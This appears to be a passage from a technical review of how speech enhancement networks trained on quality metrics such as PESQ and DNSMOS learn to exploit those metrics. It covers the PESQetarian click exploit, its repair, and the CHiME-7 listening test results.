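Ten people then rated the overall quality of 12 randomly chosen recordings on a scale from 0 to 100. SGMSE+ received the highest average rating. The median rating for MetricGAN+ was below 50, despite its lead in PESQ. Richter, Welker and colleagues also listened to the files and noticed that MetricGAN+ had strongly weakened the high frequencies, which fits the on-off masks that Fu and colleagues had found there. They suspect that it had learned to exploit how PESQ is calculated without making the speech sound natural. In very noisy recordings, SGMSE+ occasionally produced breathing or meaningless speech-like sounds.

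The panel was small, but its ratings are direct evidence that an enhancer can sound worse than another and still get a slightly higher PESQ score. They don't show that training on PESQ made MetricGAN+ sound worse, because the test did not include the same network trained on an ordinary loss. SGMSE+ is also much larger, with 65.6 million weights to MetricGAN+'s 1.9 million. The result is compatible with the earlier test, in which listeners preferred MetricGAN to the same network trained on L1. Training on PESQ may make a simple enhancer sound better and still leave it sounding much worse than a more capable one with the same PESQ score.

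The Hamburg group also tested how well versions trained on VoiceBank-DEMAND handled unfamiliar speech and noise. MetricGAN+ still raised PESQ from 2.01 to 2.13, but it lowered POLQA from 2.64 to 2.47. Listeners' ratings of MetricGAN+ and Conv-TasNet dropped much more than those of SGMSE+. A high score on VoiceBank-DEMAND is therefore a poor predictor of how an enhancer will sound on other recordings.

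### One model, four weights on PESQ

A comparison between different networks can't isolate the effect of the loss. Richter, de Oliveira and Gerkmann came closer by training one network four times with different weights on PESQ. Their model is a Schrödinger bridge, a relative of SGMSE+ that starts directly from the noisy speech and moves towards the clean speech in small steps. At each step the network predicts the clean spectrogram $S$, so its prediction $\hat S$ and the corresponding waveform $\hat s$ can go straight into a loss:

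$$\mathcal L=\|\hat S-S\|_2^2+\alpha\,\|\hat s-s\|_1-\alpha_P\,\text{PESQ}(\hat s,s)$$

Only the weight $\alpha_P$ changed between the four versions. These are the scores on VoiceBank-DEMAND:

| Weight on PESQ | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.91 | 4.15 | 19.4 dB | 3.59 |
| 0.00025 | 3.44 | 4.20 | 15.3 dB | 3.58 |
| 0.0005 | 3.50 | 4.25 | 14.1 dB | 3.55 |
| 0.001 | 3.70 | 4.15 | 8.3 dB | 3.44 |

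From the first row to the last, PESQ rises by 0.79, POLQA shows no net change, and DNSMOS falls by 0.15. SI-SDR drops to 8.3 decibels, about the same as the noisy input's 8.4. This drop means the error grows from about a ninetieth of the speech energy to a seventh.

The fall in SI-SDR doesn't prove that the speech sounds worse, because SI-SDR also penalizes changes in phase and tone that people barely notice. The flat POLQA is more informative, because a large audible improvement should raise POLQA as well as PESQ. POLQA did rise at the middle weights, by up to 0.10, while PESQ rose by 0.59. A little PESQ in the loss may therefore have helped slightly, but most of the PESQ gain seems specific to that metric. Richter and colleagues say their loss improves perceptual quality, but they did not test this with listeners.

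High PESQ doesn't have to come with such losses on other metrics. In the same comparison, SEMamba had a PESQ of 3.56, the highest POLQA (4.33) and SI-SDR (19.7 decibels) of any system, and a DNSMOS of 3.58. The bridge with a weight of 0.0005 had almost the same PESQ, but its SI-SDR was 5.6 decibels lower, a difference that can't be seen from PESQ alone.

The 2026 comparison of fast enhancers shows a similar gap. Its PESQ-trained bridge scores 3.55 in PESQ, compared with 2.86 for SGMSE+, but it leads by only 0.02 in DNSMOS and is 4.5 decibels lower in SI-SDR.

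## The PESQetarian, a model built to exploit PESQ

CMGAN and its successors combine PESQ with losses that keep the output close to the clean speech, and MetricGAN+ can only scale the cells of a spectrogram up or down. In 2024, De Oliveira and colleagues in the Hamburg group dropped both restrictions to see what PESQ alone rewards. They trained a network, the PESQetarian, that can output any spectrogram and has PESQ as its only loss. Its PESQ of 3.82 on VoiceBank-DEMAND is higher than that of SEMamba or any of the Schrödinger bridges, but listeners rated its output below the unprocessed noisy recordings.

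### One network, three losses

The experiment compares three versions of one enhancer that differ only in their loss. All use NCSN++, the network inside SGMSE+, cut down to about 30 million weights. It outputs the enhanced spectrogram in one step instead of the 30 that SGMSE+ takes. De Oliveira and colleagues trained each version for up to 200 passes through the VoiceBank-DEMAND training data and kept the checkpoint with the best PESQ on two speakers they had set aside.

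The baseline version minimizes the squared error of the waveform, while the PESQetarian minimizes torch-pesq, a differentiable rewrite of PESQ from the International Audio Laboratories in Erlangen, Germany. According to AudioLabs' *API Docs*, torch-pesq follows the ITU standard closely, with two main differences. It leaves out time alignment, which an enhancer doesn't need because its output is already aligned with its input, and it sets the levels with a different kind of filter. When torch-pesq is used as a loss, it also skips PESQ's final S-shaped curve and returns the weighted disturbances, which are zero for identical recordings and have no upper limit.

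AudioLabs warns in the introduction to its *torch pesq* package that this PESQ loss alone works poorly for noise suppression, and recommends combining it with SI-SDR. Its own noise suppressor, trained on that combination, scored about 0.1 PESQ points higher than a version trained on the absolute error of the waveform.

The third version, the PESQ-SDR model, does the opposite of what they recommend. Its loss is

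$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{torch-pesq}}+(1-\alpha)\,\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{SDR}},\qquad \alpha=0.9,\ \beta=0.5$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{SDR}}$ falls as SI-SDR falls. Training therefore rewards a good PESQ and a large error at the same time, with a weight of 0.9 on the PESQ term and 0.05 on the distortion term. De Oliveira and colleagues added this version to find out how badly a network can distort speech before PESQ objects.

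### The scores

These are the averages on the VoiceBank-DEMAND test set. The last column is the share of words that a speech recognizer got wrong:

| Version | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | ESTOI | DNSMOS | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (noisy speech) | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 dB | 0.79 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 dB | 0.87 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 dB | 0.84 | 2.06 | 8.5% |
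| PESQ-SDR model | 3.26 | 1.44 | −70.6 dB | 0.72 | 1.70 | 60.4% |

The PESQetarian scores more than a point higher on PESQ than the squared-error version but does worse on every other metric. Its POLQA score is 1.65 points below that of the noisy speech, although this covers only 56 percent of its files because the others are too short for POLQA. Its SI-SDR is −19.8 decibels, which means the error has about 95 times as much energy as the speech.

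The problem was metric error rather than surrogate error, because the 3.82 is a score from PESQ itself, not from torch-pesq. Torch-pesq's gradients were accurate enough to raise the real PESQ score by 1.85 points over the noisy input.

ESTOI rose from 0.79 to 0.84, and the recognizer made about as many word errors as it did on the noisy speech. The words evidently stayed intelligible, although the enhancer added a lot of sound. A researcher who checked only PESQ and ESTOI would see a large gain in quality and a moderate gain in intelligibility, and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

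### The listening test

Ten audio experts listened to ten randomly chosen test recordings, each longer than four seconds. They rated five versions of each recording from 0 to 100: the outputs of the three enhancers, the clean original and the noisy mixture. The versions were unlabeled and in random order.

The squared-error version received the best ratings of the three enhancers. Both versions trained on PESQ were rated below the noisy speech, with the PESQetarian last. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute this to high-pitched artifacts, which they had noticed as soon as they played the files. On their page of audio examples, they warn visitors to turn down the volume and protect their hearing. One PESQetarian file on that page has a PESQ of 4.55, close to the maximum of 4.64.

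The PESQ-SDR model's second-to-last place overstates the quality of its raw output, which starts with a click so loud that the rest of the recording is inaudible at any safe volume. To make the speech audible, the researchers cut the first half second from every file in the test and removed the two lowest frequency bands. The remaining speech still had a grainy noise because the click had taken up nearly the whole range of values in the file, leaving few for the voice.

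### A click worth 1.5 points

The distortion term alone could have produced the click, since a huge error lowers SI-SDR wherever it occurs. To check this, the researchers replaced the first sample of each noisy test file with a large number and left every other sample unchanged. The best value varied from file to file, with a median of 666. Using 666 as the first sample of every file raised average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, without a network or any noise reduction.

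The trick relies on level alignment, in which torch-pesq scales each recording so that its power between 325 and 3,250 hertz equals a fixed value. Power is a sum of squares, so one very large sample can outweigh all the others.

A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose the noisy café recording has 64,000 samples between −1 and 1, with a typical size of 0.05. Their squares add up to

$$64{,}000\times 0.05^2=160$$

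The square of the click is $666^2=443{,}556$. With the click included, the total is 443,716, which is about 2,770 times too high. To bring that total down to the standard level, the program has to divide the samples by an extra factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{443{,}716}{160}}\approx 53$$

The woman's voice and the café noise both end up 53 times too small, or 34 decibels too quiet. If the noise was 10 decibels below her voice, it is now 44 decibels below the level speech should have at this stage. This example uses invented numbers and ignores PESQ's filtering. A one-sample click spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, but torch-pesq measures power in a band that covers little more than a third of them, so the real effect would be a few decibels smaller.

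De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the wrong level makes PESQ severely underestimate the disturbance, probably because most of the noise drops below the hearing threshold that PESQ applies in each frequency band. The voice drops too, but PESQ weights sound the enhancer added more heavily than sound that is missing.

A click of this size ought to count as a huge disturbance in its own right. It doesn't, because of where it sits. Before PESQ computes the frequencies in a frame, it multiplies the samples by a window function that fades in from zero and back out again, so that the cut edges of the frame don't produce spurious frequencies. Torch-pesq uses frames of 512 samples by default, and the Hann window for that length is

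$$w(n)=\tfrac12\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi n}{512}\right)$$

The window is zero at the first sample ($n=0$, $w(0)=0$), so the click there becomes $666\times 0=0$ and drops out of the comparison. In the middle of the frame, where $w(256)=1$, it would have kept its full size. The click still distorts the level, because level alignment comes before the window.

The ITU's guide to PESQ recommends at least half a second of silence at the start and end of a recording. With that silence in front, the click would land well inside a frame and PESQ would register it. Benchmark evaluations usually score the files without adding silence, so PESQ can miss a click at the first sample.

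The researchers found this explanation by reading the source code of torch-pesq after training had produced the exploit. The network had no access to the code, but the gradients it received were enough for it to learn to exploit a weakness in a standard that engineers had used for more than two decades.

### The repair and its limit

The same analysis led to a simple repair of torch-pesq, which replaces the sum of the squared samples with their 85th percentile multiplied by the number of samples. In a file of 64,000 samples, one click shifts the percentile by only one place in the ranking, whether the click is 6 or 666. On the VoiceBank-DEMAND test set, the repaired torch-pesq still has a correlation of 0.973 with PESQ, and the click no longer helps.

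But the repair applies to torch-pesq, and the scores in published tables come from the unrepaired standard. It also fixes only one flaw. The PESQetarian reached a higher PESQ than the click did, using high-pitched sounds unrelated to the first sample. De Oliveira and colleagues don't explain these sounds in as much detail as the click, so nobody yet knows which part of PESQ would have to change to prevent them.

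*How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (2026) repeats this kind of repair in a loop for neural networks that predict MOS. An attack searches for changes to a recording that raise the predicted score, a detector flags the successful attacks, and the predictor then trains on what the attack found. The search changes the compressed representation inside a neural codec rather than individual waveform samples. The share of recordings with a flagged attack measures how easily the predictor can be fooled. This loop can remove the weaknesses its attacks find, but an enhancer may find others, as the PESQetarian did.

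### Optimizing six recordings directly

De Oliveira and colleagues also tried a simpler attack without a network, so they didn't need a trick that works on thousands of recordings. They took six noisy recordings from the test set and treated every sample as a free parameter, which gives 64,000 parameters for a four-second file. They then ran gradient descent for 25,000 steps to lower the torch-pesq loss against the clean recording, and kept the first and last few hundred samples fixed to rule out the click trick.

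| Metric | Noisy | Optimized |
|---|---|---|
| torch-pesq | 1.89 | 4.40 |
| PESQ | 1.91 | 3.76 |
| POLQA | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| SI-SDR | 8.5 dB | 0.5 dB |
| ESTOI | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| DNSMOS | 2.63 | 2.08 |

The clean recording itself would have been a perfect solution, since it makes the loss zero, but the procedure produced something different. When the researchers listened to the files, they heard distortions, and some of the noise was louder than before.

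This table shows both surrogate error and metric error. Torch-pesq and PESQ differ by 0.02 points at the start and by 0.64 at the end, because the optimization had begun to exploit the small differences between the two programs. For some recordings, PESQ rose for most of the run and then fell while the loss kept improving, much as it did with the frozen Quality-Net. Someone monitoring the real PESQ could have stopped at that point. Stopping early would not have fixed the metric error, though, since PESQ was still 1.85 points above its starting value at the end, while every other independent score had dropped.

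On the same six audio examples, the PESQetarian averages a PESQ of 3.68, compared with 3.76 for direct optimization, and it scores higher on three of them. Direct optimization had access to the clean recording through the metric and took 25,000 steps per file, while the PESQetarian processes only the noisy recording in a single pass. The network has therefore learned a general way to exploit PESQ that works on speakers and noises it wasn't trained on.

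DNSMOS is even easier to raise this way. In *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission*, Klement, Masuyama and colleagues (2026) started from the output of a system that extracts one talker from a conversation. They allowed each sample to change by at most 0.01, penalized changes to the spectrogram, and took 200 steps per recording. The overall DNSMOS rose from 2.83 to 4.18. A speech recognizer's error rate did not change, and neither did the score from the older P.808 version of DNSMOS, which is a separate network.

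The optimization for PESQ had to make the recordings audibly worse to get a high score, but Klement and colleagues describe their change to the audio as barely perceptible. Their attack would not harm the listener, but the much better score it produces would ruin a ranking. Several competing systems in the same challenge had a DNSMOS above 3.5, although clean studio recordings get only about 3.2, and Klement and colleagues suspect that some teams had unintentionally trained their systems to produce a similar effect.

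### Ordinary systems with PESQ in the loss

An obvious objection is that De Oliveira and colleagues used a loss by itself, against its developers' advice, and hardly anyone builds an enhancer that way. They say the PESQetarian is for research only, and they caution that the loopholes a network finds depend on the weights in the loss and on the network's random starting values, so another training run might not find the same ones. The experiment proves that speech can have a very high PESQ score and still sound awful, but it can't show how much harm PESQ does as one loss among several.

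The four Schrödinger bridges give a first indication of the same pattern in a milder form, since a larger weight on PESQ raised their PESQ and lowered their SI-SDR. Richter and colleagues noticed the resemblance to the PESQetarian, but they had no listener ratings.

Two years after the PESQetarian, part of the same group supplied them. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, took three of the bridges and added SEMamba, which they trained once with its PESQ discriminator and once without. All of these systems had trained on VoiceBank-DEMAND. The researchers tested them there and on EARS-WHAM, a harder set of 886 recordings with unfamiliar voices and noise:

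| System | PESQ in the loss | VoiceBank: PESQ | VoiceBank: POLQA | EARS: PESQ | EARS: POLQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | none | 2.91 | 4.32 | 1.85 | 2.98 |
| Bridge | weight 0.0005 | 3.56 | 4.40 | 2.26 | 3.13 |
| Bridge | weight 0.001 | 3.73 | 4.22 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| SEMamba | none | 3.35 | 4.44 | 2.21 | 3.26 |
| SEMamba | discriminator | 3.42 | 4.43 | 2.16 | 3.14 |

(The values for the bridges differ slightly from those that Richter and colleagues reported.)

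Twelve audio experts then compared pairs of recordings in a soundproof booth, all at the same loudness, without knowing which system had produced which. After three practice pairs, each expert judged 48 pairs, and five more pairs spread through the session served as attention checks. Overall, the experts preferred the systems without PESQ in the loss. For the bridges, the researchers summarized the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, in which a system of strength $a$ is preferred to one of strength $b$ in a share $a/(a+b)$ of comparisons. The strengths were 0.534 without PESQ, 0.371 with the middle weight and 0.095 with the high weight. Under this model, the bridge without PESQ is preferred to the middle-weight one in 59 percent of comparisons and to the high-weight one in 85 percent. The experts also preferred SEMamba without PESQ, and this preference was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

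The preference depended on the recordings. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, the bridge with the middle weight did about as well as the one without PESQ, and the two versions of SEMamba were also close. The versions without PESQ won about 15 percentage points more of their comparisons on EARS-WHAM than on VoiceBank-DEMAND. Training with a small amount of PESQ therefore seems nearly harmless on familiar recordings but harmful on others, and a benchmark with matching training and test data can't reveal that harm.

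Training with the discriminator did not even improve SEMamba's PESQ on EARS-WHAM, where the model scored 2.16 with it and 2.21 without it. De Oliveira and colleagues suspect that the discriminator overfitted to VoiceBank-DEMAND, the only data it trained on. Its predicted PESQ for the SEMamba version it helped train was 0.08 points below the true score on VoiceBank-DEMAND and 0.41 points below on EARS-WHAM. The bridges, whose loss used torch-pesq instead of a trained PESQ predictor, kept their PESQ advantage on the unfamiliar EARS-WHAM recordings.

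POLQA, the usual held-out metric, scored the bridge with the middle PESQ weight highest on both test sets, while listeners leaned towards the one trained without PESQ. This supports the concern that POLQA shares some of PESQ's errors. DistillMOS, a network trained on listener ratings, ranked the three bridges in the same order as listeners did, but it slightly favoured the PESQ-trained SEMamba on EARS-WHAM, so it isn't a safe replacement either.

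The follow-up also has limits. It comes from the laboratory that made the PESQetarian, and it tested only two families of enhancers with a dozen listeners. The pairs did not include the noisy recordings, so the results don't show whether the PESQ-trained systems, like the PESQetarian, sounded worse than no enhancement.

They also seem to contradict the earlier tests by Koizumi's team, Martín-Doñas and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues, in which listeners preferred PESQ training. The enhancers in those tests were much weaker, and most could only apply a mask. A weak enhancer leaves a lot of audible noise, so the easiest way to raise its PESQ score is to remove more of that noise, which listeners like. SEMamba and the bridge remove most of the noise even without PESQ training. Any further gains in PESQ may come mainly from places where PESQ scores differ from listeners' judgments. No experiment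 has tested this explanation directly, for example by adding PESQ to the loss of a weak and a strong enhancer and playing the output of both to the same listeners.

Since the PESQetarian, researchers have mostly kept PESQ but combined it with other losses. *Investigating training objective for flow matching-based speech enhancement* (2025) cites the unnatural distortions from direct PESQ training and adds an SI-SDR term alongside the PESQ term. *QC-GAN* (2026) uses five losses, with a weight of 0.9 on the spectrogram's magnitudes and 0.05 each on a differentiable PESQ and a MetricGAN discriminator. These weights are a poor measure of PESQ's influence, which also depends on the size of each term's gradients. Listeners rejected the bridge even though its PESQ term had a weight of only 0.001.

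*HAMMER* (2026) keeps the standard losses as an anchor and adds a softened version of PESQ. It also adds a loss on the log-likelihood ratio, which measures changes in the broad shape of the spectrum, because PESQ doesn't constrain that shape explicitly. This is a sensible safeguard, but it makes the evaluation less independent of the training. *HAMMER* reports PESQ and three composite scores for speech, background and overall quality, and the speech and overall scores depend almost entirely on PESQ and the log-likelihood ratio. De Oliveira and colleagues found, on their own data, that PESQ accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the overall score and the log-likelihood ratio for almost 9 percent. For the speech score, the shares were 59 and 40 percent.

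## A DNSMOS-trained system in the CHiME-7 listening test

PESQ and STOI compare the output with a clean recording, so an enhancer trained on them can learn only from speech and noise mixed on a computer. DNSMOS needs no reference, so an enhancer can also train on real recordings from cafés and living rooms. In 2021, listeners liked an enhancer trained this way. In 2023, a University of Sheffield team entered an enhancer trained to raise DNSMOS in the public CHiME-7 challenge. The Sheffield enhancer had the highest overall DNSMOS of all the entries and the lowest overall rating in the listening test.

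### MetricGAN-U

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *MetricGAN-U*, took the clean speech out of MetricGAN+ (the U stands for "unsupervised"). The discriminator takes in one recording instead of a pair, and it learns to predict the scores of the noisy speech $x$ and the enhanced speech $G(x)$:

$$\mathcal L_D=\mathbb E_x\left[\left(D(G(x))-Q'(G(x))\right)^2+\left(D(x)-Q'(x)\right)^2\right]$$

$Q'$ is DNSMOS, normalized to between 0 and 1. The generator trains to raise the discriminator's output to 1, as in the earlier versions. The team used the first version of DNSMOS, which predicts a single MOS. It was available only as an online service, so the discriminator had to supply the gradients.

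The generator was again a small recurrent network that outputs a mask between 0 and 1. It trained on the noisy recordings of VoiceBank-DEMAND without their clean counterparts. Fu and colleagues evaluated it at two points, once where PESQ peaked on the validation set and once after all 600 passes through the data:

| Enhancer | Clean speech in training | PESQ | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (noisy speech) | | 1.97 | 3.05 |
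| Wiener filter | no | 2.22 | 3.05 |
| recurrent network, squared error | yes | 2.71 | 3.37 |
| MetricGAN-U, stopped at peak PESQ | no | 2.45 | 2.89 |
| MetricGAN-U, full training | no | 2.13 | 3.15 |

PESQ and DNSMOS rank the two versions differently. At the PESQ peak, DNSMOS was lower than for the noisy speech, and by the end of training DNSMOS had risen by 0.26 while PESQ had fallen by 0.32. Even the final version had a lower DNSMOS than an ordinary network trained on squared error, so MetricGAN-U did not raise its target metric very much.

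Fifteen people then rated 40 test recordings in three versions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The fully trained MetricGAN-U averaged 3.56, the Wiener filter 3.39 and the noisy speech 3.08, and MetricGAN-U's lead over both was statistically significant. Training on DNSMOS can therefore improve on unprocessed speech. Listeners didn't rate the squared-error network or the version with the higher PESQ, so the test doesn't show which of the two metrics was the better guide. DNSMOS was slightly wrong about the Wiener filter, which listeners rated about 0.3 points above the noisy speech even though the two had practically the same DNSMOS.

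Fu and colleagues also used the method to remove reverberation, the echo of a room. Their target was SRMR, a hand-written score that compares the slow fluctuations in loudness typical of speech with the faster ones that reverberation adds. In early experiments, the generator easily pushed SRMR above 10, although the reverberant recordings averaged only about 6. It could do this by exaggerating the slow fluctuations as well as by reducing the fast ones. The researchers therefore added a penalty for moving away from the input:

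$$\mathcal L_G=\mathbb E_x\left[\left(D(G(x))-s\right)^2+0.6\,\|G(x)-x\|^2\right]$$

With the penalty, SRMR rose to 8.3, and 15 listeners gave the output an average rating of 3.14, compared with 2.92 for the reverberant speech. The penalty discourages large changes, which rules out many of the easy ways to inflate a score, and it can be computed without a clean recording.

### The CHiME-7 task

CHiME is a series of challenges on processing speech recorded in everyday surroundings. The seventh included a task called UDASE, short for unsupervised domain adaptation for conversational speech enhancement. Its recordings came from 20 real dinner parties in 20 homes, as Leglaive, Borne and colleagues describe in *The CHiME-7 UDASE task*. Four people at each party wore microphones at their ears while they cooked, ate and talked. The organizers removed the stretches in which the wearer was speaking,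 to imitate what a hearing device should enhance. The remaining clips contain up to three other voices over party noise.

Nobody has clean versions of these recordings. The teams received about 83 hours of them for training, and could also use LibriMix, a synthetic dataset of audiobook speech with added noise. The challenge was to adapt an enhancer trained on the synthetic recordings to the party recordings.

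The entries were hard to judge for the same reason. The organizers computed DNSMOS on party clips with a single speaker. For SI-SDR, which needs a reference, they built a synthetic test set called reverberant LibriCHiME-5. It combines audiobook speech, echo measured in real homes, and noise recorded at the parties when nobody was talking.

Three teams submitted five systems, and the organizers added their own baselines. The three best systems by overall DNSMOS and the three best by SI-SDR qualified for the listening test, with at most one system per team on each list. Two systems were on both lists, so the test included four. A system could therefore qualify with a high DNSMOS even if its SI-SDR was poor.

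### Sheffield's entry

Close, Ravenscroft and colleagues (2023) say in *The University of Sheffield CHiME-7 UDASE Challenge Speech Enhancement System* that they chose DNSMOS as a target because the challenge ranked systems mainly by MOS. Their generator is the network from CMGAN, which can add sound as well as mask it.

The discriminator approximates DNSMOS, which according to Close and colleagues was not publicly available in a form that supplies gradients. The audio first passes through the early layers of HuBERT, a network that learned general speech features from 960 hours of audiobooks. These layers stay fixed during training and turn each short stretch of audio into 512 numbers. A recurrent network then converts the numbers into a single predicted score. It trains on the true DNSMOS scores of clean, noisy and enhanced speech, and also on replayed outputs and the outputs of a second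 generator, as in the same group's earlier work.

The generator's loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L_G=\gamma_1\,\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}+\gamma_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{time}}+\gamma_3\,\mathcal L_{\text{TF}}$$

The first part rewards a high predicted DNSMOS, and the other two measure the error in the waveform and the spectrogram relative to the clean speech. The paper gives the weights as 1, 0.2 and 0.05. The DNSMOS term has a weight of 1 in the equation, but the paper also says that setting $\gamma_3$ to zero switches this term off, which would make its weight 0.05. The smaller value is more plausible, because CMGAN also gave its discriminator the smallest of the three weights.

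Close and colleagues trained on LibriMix for 200 rounds, using 100 randomly chosen recordings in each, and then fine-tuned for 20 rounds on the development part of reverberant LibriCHiME-5. They did not use the 83 hours of party recordings. They also used DNSMOS to choose the model, keeping the checkpoint with the best score on the target metric. They tried all three DNSMOS outputs as targets and submitted a system trained on SIG, the predicted rating of the speech itself.

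The following results come from versions with SIG as the target. The DNSMOS scores are for real party clips, and SI-SDR is for the synthetic test set:

| Training | SIG | BAK | OVRL | SI-SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (noisy speech) | 3.48 | 2.92 | 2.84 | 6.59 dB |
| waveform and spectrogram losses only | 3.34 | 3.54 | 2.87 | 6.61 dB |
| all three losses | 3.76 | 3.85 | 3.29 | 4.71 dB |
| all three losses, fine-tuned | 3.98 | 3.90 | 3.45 | 3.55 dB |
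| DNSMOS discriminator only | 3.72 | 1.58 | 2.66 | −30.97 dB |

Adding the discriminator raised both SIG and OVRL by 0.42 points and lowered SI-SDR by 1.9 decibels, to well below that of the noisy speech. Fine-tuning raised SIG and OVRL further and lowered SI-SDR further.

The submitted systems came from another training run with a different random seed. In the organizers' evaluation, the fine-tuned version had an OVRL of 3.56 and an SI-SDR of 4.7 decibels, compared with 3.40 and 7.8 decibels without fine-tuning. The latter SI-SDR is 3 decibels better than that of the same setup in the table, so the seed has a large effect on SI-SDR. Listeners heard the fine-tuned version because each team was allowed only one system and this one had the higher DNSMOS.

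### DNSMOS as the only loss

The last row of the table shows the DNSMOS counterpart of the PESQetarian, a generator that Close and colleagues trained on the discriminator alone, without the waveform and spectrogram losses. SIG rose from 3.48 to 3.72, nearly as much as with all three losses. They found the output heavily distorted, with "barely any of the original signal retained". Its SI-SDR of −31 decibels means the error has more than a thousand times as much energy as the speech.

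This SIG score comes from DNSMOS, not from the discriminator, so the error is in the metric. DNSMOS predicted that listeners would find the speech more natural than in the original recording, although hardly any speech was left. Close and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that DNSMOS's training data included no audio distorted in this way, which would make its output for such audio meaningless.

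The BAK score of 1.58, far below the noisy speech's 2.92, was clearly a sign of a problem. BAK would not have revealed the problem if it had been the training target, since a version trained only on BAK scored 3.78 on it with an SI-SDR of −67 decibels. White noise has an SI-SDR of −55 decibels on the same test set, so by this measure the output was even less related to the speech than white noise is. A version trained only on OVRL was just as distorted, and its OVRL score of 2.70 was below the noisy speech's 2.84. In that case the discriminator's gradients must have been misleading too.

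MetricGAN-U also trained on a DNSMOS discriminator alone, but its listeners were satisfied. The difference may come from the generators. MetricGAN-U could only turn down parts of the noisy recording, while the Sheffield network could output any spectrogram. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two systems also used different versions of DNSMOS and different data.

### The winning entry

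Northwestern Polytechnical University in China and the technology company ByteDance submitted a joint system that also has a MetricGAN discriminator. Zhang, Han and colleagues built it around RemixIT, the method used in the organizers' baseline (*The NWPU-ByteAudio System for CHiME-7 Task 2 UDASE Challenge*).

RemixIT makes its own training pairs from unlabeled recordings. A "teacher" network, trained beforehand on synthetic data, splits each party recording into an estimate of the speech and an estimate of the noise. The program shuffles the noise estimates between recordings and adds them back to the speech estimates. A "student" network then learns to recover the teacher's speech estimates from these mixtures, and the program regularly updates the teacher from the student. The speech estimates are imperfect targets, but the noise in the mixtures comes from real parties.

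Zhang and colleagues tried both PESQ and DNSMOS as the discriminator's metric. On synthetic development data, the network had an SI-SDR of 8.83 decibels when trained with PESQ and 8.66 decibels with DNSMOS, so they chose PESQ. They trained the discriminator to predict PESQ while the teacher trained on synthetic data, then froze it while the student adapted to the party recordings, which have no true PESQ scores.

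A frozen predictor is risky, as the experiments with Quality-Net showed, but here it was a small part of the loss:

$$\mathcal L=5\,\mathcal L_{\text{SI-SNR}}+\mathcal L_{\text{wave}}+\mathcal L_{\text{mag}}+\mathcal L_{\text{complex}}+\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}$$

The first term is a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, and improving it by one decibel lowers the loss by at least 5. The discriminator's term can't change by more than about 1, because it is the squared difference between two numbers from 0 to 1. The student could therefore gain very little by lowering the discriminator's term if that made the signal worse.

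The team also trained on noise extracted from the party recordings and on noisy speech from a separate network that imitates party noise. Finally, they applied perceptual contrast stretching to the enhanced speech. They report the scores after each stage of training:

| Stage | SI-SDR | DNSMOS OVRL |
|---|---|---|
| none (noisy speech) | 6.59 dB | 2.84 |
| synthetic data, with the PESQ discriminator | 8.79 dB | 3.03 |
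| fine-tuning on imitated party noise | 9.37 dB | 3.05 |
| RemixIT | 12.04 dB | 3.04 |
| RemixIT with the frozen discriminator | 12.95 dB | 3.07 |

RemixIT made the largest difference to SI-SDR, 2.7 decibels. Keeping the discriminator during adaptation added 0.9 decibels to SI-SDR and 0.03 points to DNSMOS. The table doesn't include a version without any discriminator or one without contrast stretching, so it doesn't show how much either contributed overall.

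### The ratings

Leglaive and colleagues ran the listening test with 32 people at the University of Sheffield in July and August 2023. The other two finalists were the organizers' RemixIT baseline and ISDS1, a system from Sogang University in South Korea that used RemixIT with a different network. The organizers divided the participants into four panels of eight, and each panel rated its own set of 32 clips. With eight votes on each of the 128 clips, every system received 1,024 votes on each of the three rating scales.

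In the practice session, where everyone heard the same prepared examples, participants rated the quality of undamaged speech lower when the organizers added noise to it. The speech ratings for the unprocessed party clips are therefore probably a little too low, and the enhancers probably damaged the speech a little more than the ratings indicate.

These are the listeners' average ratings, which Close and colleagues list, next to the DNSMOS scores, which come from a larger set of single-speaker clips from the same test recordings:

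| System | SIG: listeners | SIG: DNSMOS | BAK: listeners | BAK: DNSMOS | OVRL: listeners | OVRL: DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPU and ByteDance | 3.41 | 3.39 | 4.30 | 3.93 | 3.11 | 3.07 |
| ISDS1 | 3.43 | 3.39 | 3.08 | 3.60 | 2.75 | 2.90 |
| none (noisy speech) | 3.97 | 3.48 | 2.20 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 2.84 |
| RemixIT baseline | 3.02 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 3.62 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Sheffield, fine-tuned | 2.63 | 3.92 | 2.75 | 3.93 | 2.14 | 3.56 |

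Sheffield's entry received the highest SIG score from DNSMOS and the lowest from listeners. DNSMOS predicted that the speech would sound better than in the unprocessed clips, but listeners rated it 1.34 points worse. Listeners also judged that the entry removed less noise than any other finalist, although its DNSMOS BAK score tied for the highest.

All four enhancers reduced the noise and damaged the speech, and both effects were statistically significant. Only the entry from NPU and ByteDance was significantly better overall than the unprocessed clips. ISDS1 did not differ significantly from the unprocessed clips (p = 0.20), and the other two were significantly worse. Before this statistical analysis, *The CHiME-7 UDASE Task* (Leglaive, Borne and colleagues, 2023) reported at the August 2023 challenge workshop that two of the four systems had improved overall quality, presumably because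 ISDS1's average was slightly higher than that of the noisy speech.

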